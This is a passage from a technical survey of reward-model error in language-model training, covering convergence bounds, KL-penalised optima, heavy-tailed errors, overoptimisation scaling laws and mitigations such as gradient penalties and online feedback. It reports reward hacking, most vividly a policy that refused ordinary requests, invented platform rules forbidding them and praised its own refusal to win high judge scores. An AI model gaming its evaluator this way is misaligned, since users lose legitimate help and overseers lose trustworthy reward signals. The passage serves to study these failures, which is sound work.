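The residual-corrected estimator has mean ∇J in every state, so the expected first-order change is η‖∇J‖². That is 0.097 per unit step in the early state and 0.034 in the later one. Proxy error affects only the variance v of the estimate. If L limits how quickly the gradient of J can change from one point to another, the expected improvement from one step is at least

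η‖∇J‖² − ½Lη²(‖∇J‖² + v).

Unless the policy is at a stationary point, a small enough step raises the expected true reward, however bad the proxy is. A worse proxy makes the gradient estimate noisier, which requires smaller steps and slows training, but the objective is still the expected true reward.

The noise can still grow a lot as the policy changes. Suppose the developer labels a random 100 out of 1,000 answers, uses no baseline and sets c = 1. In the early state, v is 0.0008, compared with 0.0018 from the 100 labels alone. In the later state, v is 0.0019, compared with 0.0004 from the labels alone, because the proxy is now off by a full point on a fifth of the answers. A value of c that reduces noise early in training can therefore increase it later.

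### Where biased gradient ascent ends up

Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, give the standard result on where such training can end. They split the bias into a part that shrinks with the true gradient and a part that need not:

‖bias‖² ≤ m‖∇J‖² + ζ², with m below 1.

Let σ² be a limit on the variance of the gradient estimate. With a step size of at most 1/L, each step raises the expected true reward by at least

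(η/2) [(1 − m)‖∇J‖² − ζ² − ηLσ²].

Over T steps the total rise can't exceed F, the gap between the starting reward and the best possible one. Adding up the steps and rearranging shows that the average of ‖∇J‖² over training is at most

[2F/(ηT) + ηLσ² + ζ²] / (1 − m).

More steps reduce the first term and smaller steps reduce the second, but neither affects ζ². So the policy is guaranteed only to reach a region where the squared gradient is about as large as the squared bias, not a stationary point of J. Ajalloeian and Stich show by example that no better general guarantee exists. With J = −½(θ − 3)² and a constant bias of 0.5, training stops at θ = 3.5, where the true gradient of −0.5 cancels the bias.

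If ζ is zero, training can still reach a stationary point, but more slowly. A binary verifier with constant error rates ρ0 and ρ1 is an example, because its bias is −(ρ0 + ρ1)∇J. With error rates of 10% and 20%, m is 0.09.

Later work extends the result, but the floor remains. *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD* (2023) covers a wider class of biased estimators, and its bound also contains a term that does not vanish however long training lasts. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation* (2024) finds the same for optimisers with adaptive step sizes, such as Adagrad and RMSProp, when the bias is constant. A bias that shrinks during training is much less of a problem. In one case in the 2024 paper, the bias term falls as n^(−1/4) after n steps, and the convergence rate is the same as with no bias. A developer who keeps retraining the proxy on new labels hopes that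 its bias will shrink in a similar way.

These bounds limit the size of the gradient, which can be small at a bad policy. In the three-answer example, once the policy gives almost only the flattering answer, ∇J is close to zero, so the policy satisfies the bound even though its true reward is 0.2 out of a possible 1. Ajalloeian and Stich construct a case in which a biased method moves away from the optimum forever. They also bound the lost reward, but only by assuming that ‖∇J‖² is at least some fixed multiple of that loss. Softmax policies don't satisfy this assumption because their gradient vanishes whenever they concentrate on a single answer, even a bad one.

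### Accurate proxies that train slowly

The bounds also don't account for how fast a given proxy moves the policy. The proxy gradient is the covariance between r̃ and the score, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality that limited the bias also limits the gradient's length to at most √(Var(r̃)λ). Here the variance is over the policy's answers to the same prompt. A proxy that gives nearly equal rewards to all the likely answers therefore produces a tiny gradient, even if it ranks them perfectly.

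Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call this quantity the reward variance, which is distinct from the variance of the gradient estimate. They prove that when the reward variance is low, the gradient can't recover quickly during training. The time needed to raise the average true or proxy reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward variance. Cutting the reward variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold.

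Accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, ignores how far apart the rewards are. For a policy with a separate parameter for each answer, Razin and colleagues construct a perfectly accurate reward model that makes the policy learn arbitrarily slowly. They also construct one that ranks almost every pair wrongly but makes the policy learn quickly, because it gives a high reward to one good answer and low rewards to all the others.

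To test this on a language model, they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B and used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the true reward. They trained five proxies on comparisons that ArmoRM labelled. For each proxy, the comparisons used the policy's own answers on a different share of the training prompts and answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, on the rest. A sixth proxy was ArmoRM itself with its rewards multiplied by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which keeps the ranking of answers to each prompt correct. They trained the policy with RLOO for six passes over about 8,300 prompts, with three runs for each reward.

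| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's answers | Accuracy, dataset answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proxy, 100% own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Accurate but compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

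The compressed proxy raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate proxies. After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only six proxies, one of which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlations don't justify preferring inaccurate proxies.

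More surprisingly, in the first couple of passes, training on a proxy raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. The normalisation may explain part of this. Razin and colleagues put all rewards on the same overall scale, measured across prompts and answers together, but only differences between answers to the same prompt affect the expected gradient. Those differences made up about 63% of the first proxy's variance, compared with 26% of the true reward's. Scale is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. In a test with a smaller Pythia model, they rescaled each reward by its average variation within prompts, and the link between reward variance and speed remained. Multiplying a proxy's rewards by a constant didn't change the trends either, perhaps because it amplifies the noise in the gradient estimate along with the signal.

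The early lead didn't last. With longer training on a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner than with direct training and sometimes fell, as in the three-answer example. Policies trained on accurate reward models also usually reached a given true reward with less drift from the reference policy.

The best proxy also depends on the policy, because the same proxy may give clearly different rewards to one model's likely answers but nearly equal rewards to another's. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model differed between language models. In every case, training with the highest-variance reward model increased that reward model's own score the most, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward didn't rise correspondingly.

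### Harmless, helpful and harmful errors

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, by some of the same researchers, examines which individual errors matter. Its theory covers a single prompt, a softmax policy whose log-probabilities are linear in the parameters (up to a normalising constant), and exact gradients followed in infinitely small steps. In the simplest version, each answer has its own parameter, and the gradient formula is the same as in the three-answer example.

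If the proxy assigns an answer a wrong reward that is still below the policy's initial average reward, the error does little harm unless that answer was the best one, because training makes the answer less likely anyway. An error also does little harm if the policy almost never produces the answer, since the answer's reward then hardly affects training.

The second kind is benign only for a limited time. The paper's proof requires the answer's initial probability to be below a limit that falls exponentially with training time. If each answer has its own parameter, every extra unit of time lowers the limit by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The flattering answer, which started at 5% and eventually took over, shows why no proof can cover unlimited time.

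Some proxy errors help training. Suppose an answer is mediocre, meaning better than the policy's current average but worse than the best answer, and the policy gives it much more often than the best one. Because growth is proportional to probability, training on the true reward first makes the mediocre answer more probable, while the best answer loses probability. Once the mediocre answer dominates, the gradient almost vanishes and training stalls. A proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low reward prevents it from dominating and so avoids the stall.

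Harmful errors come in two forms. If the proxy rates a bad answer above the best one, training can end with the policy giving the bad answer. If the proxy gives the bad answer only a mediocre reward, the policy may still stall there for a long time before moving on.

#### The stalling theorem

The theorem behind these categories compares training on the true reward r with training on a proxy that is correct except that it gives the mediocre answer the lowest reward. If the best answer has initial probability π*, coming close to the best possible reward takes time at least of order π*^(−14/13) with the true reward and at most of order 1/π* with the proxy. The difference between the two times grows without limit as π* approaches zero, but the ratio of the two bounds grows slowly, rising about threefold when the best answer becomes a million times rarer.

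The researchers tested the prediction with five answers, of which the best had a reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and three bad ones had −1. The mediocre answer started with a probability of 50% and the best one with 5%, 10% or 15%. Training on the true reward stalled at the mediocre answer, and it stalled for longer when the best answer started out less likely. When the proxy gave the mediocre answer −1, the policy moved to the best answer without stalling. Estimating the gradient from sampled answers gave similar results. The full theorem requires, among other things, that the best answer starts below about 1.4% and that the bad ones together start with at most 8%. The test runs were well outside that range, so the effect also occurs in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

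The result changes when answers share parameters, as they do in a neural network. If raising the mediocre answer's probability tends to lower the best one's, the delay is longer, and the policy may never reach the best answer. If the two answers are similar enough that their probabilities rise together, the mediocre answer need not delay learning the best one. For very similar answers, rewarding the mediocre one may even be necessary for reaching the best one.

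### Why a biased gradient can arrive first

In the five-answer test with the best answer at 5%, the helpful proxy fails the first-order condition. Following the true gradient raises the true reward by 0.23 per unit step, while following the proxy gradient lowers it by 0.0085.

If we follow both gradients in very small steps, the average true reward under proxy training first falls from 0 to about −0.02, then climbs, passing 0.9 at about time 18. Direct training has the higher average true reward for roughly the first two thirds of that period. But by time 18 it has reached only about 0.75, and its probability of giving the best answer has dropped from 5% to about 1%.

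The first-order condition compares directions only for the next small step. For a step of a given length, moving along ∇J increases J the most, but doing so at every step can lead to a plateau that a biased gradient can avoid. The biased gradient can therefore be faster over many steps. This is consistent with the convergence bound, which limits how large the true gradient can remain on average but doesn't compare the speed of two methods. In this example the proxy and the true reward also agree on the best answer, so the bias changes only the path training takes to reach it.

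The initial reward variance, 0.82 for the true reward and 0.19 for the proxy, wouldn't have predicted this result. The true reward does produce faster progress at first, but its variance falls sharply as the policy settles on the mediocre answer.

The residual correction removes helpful errors along with harmful ones. The corrected gradient equals ∇J in expectation, so the policy tends toward the same plateau as one trained on true rewards alone. To keep the helpful errors, a developer would have to know which answers are mediocre and that the policy can find better ones. The policy may not find them, because exact gradients include every possible answer but a real training run uses only the answers it samples.

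### Thirteen reward models

The categories suggest a better way to score reward models. Ordinary accuracy counts every misranked pair as an error. The harm-aware accuracy in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* does not count a misranking if the worse answer's proxy reward is below the policy's average on that prompt, because training is unlikely to reinforce that answer.

The researchers trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 public reward models. ArmoRM again served as the true reward. The table shows the increase in true reward, averaged over three runs, for four of the reward models.

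| Reward model | Accuracy | Llama 3B | Llama 1B | OLMo 1B | Qwen 1.7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OffsetBias 8B | 86.4% | 0.278 | 0.376 | 0.236 | 2.187 |
| GRM 3B | 85.0% | 0.374 | 0.457 | 0.218 | 2.257 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 82.8% | 0.220 | −1.945 | 0.281 | −0.969 |
| RM-Gemma 2B | 77.8% | 0.329 | 0.403 | 0.275 | 2.011 |

Of the 13 reward models, GRM was the best for three of the language models but ranked eleventh for OLMo. InternLM2 was the best for OLMo but made two other language models much worse. A GPT-4 judge confirmed the collapse of the smaller Llama model, preferring the trained model's answers to the original's less than 1% of the time.

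Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the increase in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its rank correlation with the increase stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The problem with InternLM2 wasn't clear from this measure. On the Qwen model, InternLM2 had higher harm-aware accuracy than seven other reward models that each raised the true reward by more than 2. Giving more weight to pairs that the policy was likely to produce didn't consistently improve the predictions, and measuring accuracy on a standard benchmark instead of the training prompts made them much worse. A developer with some true-reward labels is better off checking the true reward during a short training run than relying on any of these scores.

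### Partial credit

Stalling also affects rewards that developers write by hand. Suppose an answer is worthless unless it satisfies two constraints. A reward of half a point for each constraint is then a proxy that gives mediocre rewards to worthless answers.

The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 4,000 prompts, each followed by the same two instructions about the answer's form. One version of the reward gave half a point per instruction, and the other gave one point only if the answer followed both. When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one. With the all-or-nothing reward, the model learned both in only about half of the runs. In the rest it learned neither, presumably because it produced too few fully correct answers to learn from.

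When the model initially followed both instructions about equally often, either reward tended to work. With some other pairs of instructions, the model learned to follow both with partial credit but not with the all-or-nothing reward, often because it almost never followed both at the start. The paper cites earlier work in which developers of such tasks got better results by starting with partial credit and later switching to the all-or-nothing reward. The policy then trains on the biased reward while fully correct answers are too rare to learn from, and the switch removes the bias before the policy can converge on answers that earn only half the points.

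## What happens when the proxy is optimised hard

Developers who train on a proxy alone often add a KL penalty to keep the policy near the reference policy. For any penalty, we can write down the policy that training approaches, and so predict which of the proxy's errors that policy will exploit.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

For one prompt, the penalised objective is

E_π[r̃] − β KL(π‖πref),

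where E_π is the average over the answers of a policy π and β is the weight of the penalty. Define a new policy by

π*(y|x) = πref(y|x) exp(r̃(x, y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r̃ and substituting the result into the objective gives

β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is zero if π = π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the optimum.

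Since r̃ = r + e, the optimum multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and by exp(e/β). An answer that the proxy overrates by one point therefore gains as much as an answer that is really one point better. At β = 0.1, one point multiplies an answer's weight by exp(10), or about 22,000.

The three-answer example from the previous section shows how the proxy's errors come to dominate. The bad, good and flattering answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 0.2 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 1.2. Their probabilities under the reference policy are 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05.

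| β | Good | Flattering | Proxy reward | True reward | KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no training | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 1.02 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.59 | 1.36 |
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 1.18 | 0.29 | 2.42 |

As the penalty gets weaker, the true reward peaks at about 0.79 and then falls below its starting value. Differentiating the optimum with respect to 1/β shows where the peak lies, because the slope of the average true reward is

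Cov(r, r̃),

taken over the answers of π* itself. Loosening the penalty helps as long as the two rewards are positively correlated on the answers the policy now gives. In the example, that correlation reaches zero near β = 0.27.

Gradient ascent without a penalty did better on the same example, reaching a true reward of 0.97 before the reward fell. A plain policy gradient raises the probability of rare answers slowly, and the flattering answer starts out rare. The penalised optimum multiplies each answer's initial probability by a factor that depends only on the proxy reward, so starting out rare does less to hold back the flattering answer. Stopping an unpenalised run early can therefore produce a quite different policy from training to convergence with a penalty.

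### Worst-case bounds

Suppose the proxy is never wrong by more than ε on any answer. Switching from r to r̃ then changes any policy's average reward by at most ε. Let π₁ have the highest average true reward and π₂ the highest average proxy reward. The proxy puts π₂ at least level with π₁, and it can have flattered π₂ by at most ε and shortchanged π₁ by at most ε, so

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ 2ε.

The same argument works when both objectives include a KL penalty. An example with two answers shows that the bound can't be improved. If the better answer's true reward is higher by slightly less than 2ε, the proxy can underrate that answer by ε and overrate the other by ε, which reverses their order.

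Constant offsets don't affect the optimum, so we can remove them before applying the bound. In the two-answer example the errors are −0.4 and +0.9, which gives a bound of 1.8. Subtracting 0.25 from both makes them −0.65 and +0.65 and lowers the bound to 1.3. The actual loss is 1, because the policy ends up giving only the worthless answer.

Timor and colleagues prove a related bound for agents that act over many steps in a learned simulator. Their Lemma 1 compares one policy's discounted return in the real environment with its return under the learned model, and limits the gap to

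ε_rew/(1 − γ) + ε_dyn γ L_r(1 + L_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ L_f(1 + L_π))].

ε_rew is the largest error in the learned reward, ε_dyn is the largest error in the predicted next state, and γ is the discount factor. The constants L_f, L_r and L_π limit how fast the next state, the reward and the policy's action can change with their inputs. The lemma requires deterministic transitions and γ L_f(1 + L_π) < 1.

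With γ = 0.99, the reward error alone may be multiplied by 100, because it can recur at every step. A language model that gets one reward per answer is a much simpler case. We know exactly how adding a token changes the text, so the second term is zero, and with a single reward the first term is ε.

Timor and colleagues found that the lemma held in all 525 configurations they tested. The bound was usually very loose, with a median of about 29 times the actual gap on a standard family of control problems and about 286 times on a synthetic benchmark. In the worst configuration of each, though, the gap came within 0.1% of the bound. These tests measured the gap for given policies, but a policy trained on the faulty reward would tend to move towards cases where the gap is large.

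Such bounds are loose, and for free text, ε also can't be measured with any set of labels, because it is a maximum over every possible answer.

### Low error on the reference policy

A developer can measure the proxy's error on answers from the reference policy. Suppose that policy produces a particular nonsense answer once in a million answers. This answer has a true reward of −1 and a proxy reward of 4, and every other answer gets 0 from both. The proxy's root-mean-square error is then only 0.005, and a test set of 10,000 labelled answers has a 1% chance of containing the nonsense answer.

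The penalised optimum gives the nonsense 0.3% of the time at β = 0.5 and 90% of the time at β = 0.25.

To see what else the developer needs to know, let w = π/πref be the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one. The average error changes by E_ref[(w − 1)e], so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|E_π[e] − E_ref[e]| ≤ √(Var_ref(e) × χ²), with χ² = E_ref[(w − 1)²].

The quantity χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies. In the nonsense example at β = 0.25, its square root is 899, and 0.005 × 899 is about 4.5. This matches the actual average error, since the policy makes a five-point error 90% of the time. The KL divergence is only about 12, so a policy can look fairly close to the reference policy by KL and be extremely far from it by chi-squared.

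### Correlated proxies

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base a guarantee on this divergence. They call r̃ a proxy if it has a positive correlation κ with r on the behaviour of some base policy, such as the reference policy. Under their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

One example is a traffic simulator in which the policy controls a few of the cars. The true reward increases as total commute time falls, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary human driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But the policy that maximises average speed blocks the on-ramps, so cars already on the motorway move freely while cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

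Their main theorem follows from a short calculation. Rescale both rewards to have mean zero and variance one under the base policy. The proxy is then κ times the true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with it and has variance 1 − κ². Moving to another policy π can change the remainder's average by at most √((1 − κ²)χ²), by the inequality above. So, in standard deviations,

gain in true reward ≥ (1/κ) [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − κ²)χ²)].

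The theorem requires that π give only answers the base policy could also give, but it assumes nothing about the shape or independence of the errors.

In the three-answer example, the correlation under the reference policy is high, at 0.90, but hard optimisation still leads to hacking. At β = 0.5, the theorem guarantees a true reward of at least 0.63, and the actual value is 0.72. At β = 0.05, it guarantees only 0.29, which is below the reference policy's 0.36, and the actual value is just above 0.29.

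The theorem suggests maximising the proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ equal to √(1 − κ²) times the proxy's standard deviation, so a better proxy needs a weaker penalty. This penalty differs from a KL penalty mainly in how it treats rare answers. Under a KL penalty, the optimal ratio w grows exponentially with the proxy reward, but under this penalty it grows only linearly, with a floor at zero. An answer that starts with a probability of one in a million therefore needs an enormous proxy reward to become common.

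Laidlaw and colleagues stress that their result can rule out hacking but can't guarantee an improvement. For a language model, a high correlation between the proxy and the true reward may come entirely from differences between prompts, which don't help the policy choose between answers to the same prompt.

The penalties were tested in five environments, with five random seeds each. In the language-model test, a larger reward model supplied the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced that to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave a median of 16.81, and the best chi-squared penalty gave 16.94. This difference is smaller than the KL scores' standard deviation of 0.27, so it is only weak evidence that chi-squared is better for language models. Choosing the best coefficient requires some true-reward labels.

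The choice of penalty matters more for agents that act over many steps, because small changes in each action can add up to very different situations. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore also penalised changes in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. In a simulation of insulin dosing, penalising changes in the action probabilities alone didn't improve on the base policy. Penalising changes in the visit frequencies closed most of the gap between the base policy and one trained on the true reward. For a language model that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

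### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask in *Catastrophic Goodhart* when a KL penalty can fail completely. Their answer depends on how common very large rewards are under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) with a > 0.

If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, they prove, some policy has an average proxy reward as high as we like and a KL divergence as close to zero as we like. The construction is simple. Take the answers with proxy rewards above a threshold t, and raise their total probability to c/t. That adds at least about c to the average reward. The cost in KL is roughly

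(c/t) log[(c/t) / P(r̃ > t)].

Suppose P(r̃ > t) = t⁻³ under the original policy, and a new policy raises the probability of answers with proxy reward above a threshold t to 10/t. With a threshold of 1,000, that probability rises from one in a billion to 1%, and the KL divergence from the original policy is about 0.15. With a threshold of a million, the KL divergence is about 0.0003. The average proxy reward rises by more than 10 in both cases. If the tail is exponential instead, with P(r̃ > t) = e⁻ᵗ, raising the average by 10 requires a KL divergence of about 10 at either threshold.

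If the true reward has a light-tailed distribution, a policy with a tiny KL divergence from the reference policy has nearly the same average true reward, so the true reward barely improves. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove that such policies exist but note that training may not find them.

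They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the average true reward under the penalised optimum grows without limit as β approaches zero. Independence helps because the factors exp(r/β) and exp(e/β) in the formula for π* then act on unrelated quantities, so the average true reward is the same as if the developer had trained on r itself with the same β. The errors account for some of the KL divergence but do no other harm.

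Independence is a strong assumption, but it isn't enough to assume only that the proxy's error averages zero at every level of true reward. In an example from the paper, the true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact when the true reward is outside the range from −1 to 1, and inside that range it has a random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The highest proxy rewards come almost entirely from mediocre answers with large positive errors, so selecting more strongly for high proxy reward can't raise the average true reward above 1.

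Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to find out which case applies in practice. One of them, Starling, gave rewards that looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, on 16,000 texts written by a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. On random strings of tokens, it was unclear whether its rewards were light-tailed. An automated search for high-scoring strings found none worth exploiting under a KL penalty. Outputting the best string 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 and incur a KL divergence of about 13.

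Light-tailed rewards suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. If the errors are light-tailed, the usual failures of reward models must come from dependence, meaning that the answers with the largest errors also tend to be bad. Kwa and colleagues favour this explanation but do not establish what causes the dependence.

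### The over-optimisation curves

The standard measurements of those failures come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human labels would have been too expensive, they used a large reward model as the true reward and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the score the large model gave the results.

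They used two methods of optimisation. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Its KL divergence from the original policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for n = 1,000. The other method was reinforcement learning. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed

- d(a − b d) for best-of-n, and
- d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning,

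where a and b are fitted constants that differ between the methods. Both curves start at zero, rise and fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve returns to zero at e times its peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, roughly in line with the logarithm of its number of parameters.

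At a given KL divergence, reinforcement learning optimised and over-optimised the proxy less than best-of-n did. However, the relationship between proxy reward and true reward was similar for both, so KL divergence is a poor scale for comparing optimisation methods.

A KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence, but gave no measurable gain in true reward. This is compatible with the language-model test by Laidlaw and colleagues, where a penalty prevented a collapse. A penalty can stop the policy before it goes far past the peak in true reward without raising that peak, and stopping early would do the same.

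Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. Their true reward was the win rate as judged by GPT-4. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Penalising long answers didn't remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. The rise and fall in true reward therefore doesn't depend on having an explicit proxy.

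### When the true reward can be fooled too

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of experiment with newer judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used an open model, gpt-oss-120b, as a stand-in for the true reward, and it scored answers from 0 to 9. They then trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict those scores. Some judges gave a score at once, and others reasoned in writing first. The judges' scores were the rewards for training three language models with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.

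The table shows how well some of the judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test set (100 is perfect agreement), and what happened to the gpt-oss-120b score of the policies trained with those judges.

| Judge | Agreement | gpt-oss-120b score by the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | collapses |
| 14B, no reasoning, given written criteria | 89.7 | collapses |
| 4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | very high |
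| 8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | very high |
| 4B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 85.1 | collapses |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 86.0 | collapses |

The judges without reasoning reproduced the older pattern. Larger ones allowed a higher peak and delayed the collapse, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it. Agreement on the test set didn't predict the outcome. The small judge with copied reasoning had lower agreement than the 14-billion-parameter judges but led to far higher scores.

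The policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B with the small reasoning judge earned those scores with a trick. It refused nearly any request, such as one for an essay on good habits, and claimed that a platform policy forbade it. It then wrote a marker suggesting that the answer had ended, praised its own refusal, and made up a policy banning exactly what the user had asked for. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs and found this pattern consistently. They rewrote the prompt for gpt-oss-120b several times to warn against the trick, but this didn't work.

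The trick also worked on a judge that had no part in the training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark judged here by GPT-4.1, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and just behind OpenAI's o3. On the harder general prompts, it scored 39.1%. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, used a related trick and scored 86.2% on the general prompts. The policies trained from the other two models didn't do as well on the benchmark.

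A likely explanation is that a judge trained to copy gpt-oss-120b's reasoning also copies its weaknesses, so an answer that exploits the judge also exploits gpt-oss-120b. The judges that developed their own reasoning had different weaknesses, and the policies trained with them scored poorly when gpt-oss-120b judged them.

This matters for any method that uses true-reward labels. The residual correction protects against errors in r̃ but not against errors in r, because it keeps the gradient unbiased with respect to whatever reward the labels come from. If gpt-oss-120b supplies the labels, the corrected gradient favours the fake refusals as soon as the policy starts to produce them, because gpt-oss-120b gives them high scores.

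### Staying where the proxy is accurate

Instead of a KL penalty, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes steering the policy towards answers on which the proxy is accurate, even if they are far from the policy's starting point. It argues that when a policy exploits an error in the proxy, a small change to the answer, such as an odd bracket, often produces a big jump in proxy reward. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar answers, such a jump must be an error.

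The method therefore maximises

E[r̃] − γ‖∇θE[r̃]‖²,

where γ is now the weight of the penalty. Steep slopes in the proxy reward lower this objective, so training favours flat regions. To estimate the penalty's gradient, the method computes the policy gradient, makes a small trial move along it, computes the gradient again at the new point, and divides the difference by the size of the move. In one of the tests this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small cost next to the 7.4 seconds it took to generate the answers.

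The proof links flatness to a lower limit on the proxy's error, but it assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise and a true reward that changes gradually. Text is discrete, and changing one digit can make a correct solution wrong, so the evidence for language models comes mainly from the experiments. The table gives win rates against reference answers. GPT-4.1-Nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the results.

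| Policy size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

The effect was larger when a small language model judged answers to school mathematics problems. Without a penalty, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% correct answers. It reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with the gradient penalty. In similar runs with a smaller policy, the hacked answers contained excessive brackets and made-up HTML tags, and the gradient norm increased as the hacking began. A developer can monitor that norm without true-reward labels.

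The paper also tested a less direct method, which keeps the KL penalty but regularly replaces the reference policy with the current one. It needs many more gradient steps. On a summarisation task it raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed value of β did as well. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model it made no difference.

According to the paper, the method could favour a region that is flat but wrong. The three-answer example has such a region, where the policy gives almost only the flattering answer. The proxy gradient there is close to zero, so the penalty has almost no effect.

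### Buying new labels during training

Instead of keeping the policy where the proxy is accurate, a developer can keep making the proxy accurate where the policy is. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, do this in a loop:

1. Train on the proxy until the expert's score starts to fall.
2. Stop, and have the expert score and review some of the current policy's answers.
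3. Use the reviews to update the proxy, and continue training.

The experiments covered two tasks, each with a stronger language model as the expert. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, which Claude Opus 4.1 scored, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment experiments, which Claude Opus 4.5 scored. In each task the proxy started as a copy of the model being trained. For each method, the table shows how much it achieved of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores, and how many times fewer expert reviews it used.

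| Proxy | Stories | Experiment plans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original, stopped at its peak | 8% | 39% |
| New grading instructions | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | up to 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on full reviews | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on more reviews | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

Rewriting the grading instructions helped with the stories, mostly in the first round, but did not help with the plans. Fine-tuning worked much better. The fine-tuned proxies were robust enough that Ye and Benton updated them at fixed intervals instead of waiting for the expert's score to fall.

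Without the written reviews, a proxy trained on the same number of labels, using only the expert's numerical scores, led to over-optimisation within 200 steps of every update. A review explains why an answer is good or bad, which seems to help the proxy score answers unlike those in its training data.

Ye and Benton also tracked the correlation between the proxy's and the expert's scores among answers to the same prompt. It fell as the policy trained and jumped after an update. They found that measuring it precisely takes on the order of a thousand labels. They also found that it doesn't reliably warn of over-optimisation, since the expert's score sometimes fell while the correlation was still positive. This is consistent with the theory, because the first-order result applies only to the next small step. Over-optimisation also proved difficult to reverse, which is a reason to check often.

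Each method was run only once or twice, and the expert is a language model. The savings are measured against having the expert score every answer in training, which nobody with an expensive expert would do.

#### A thousandfold gain?

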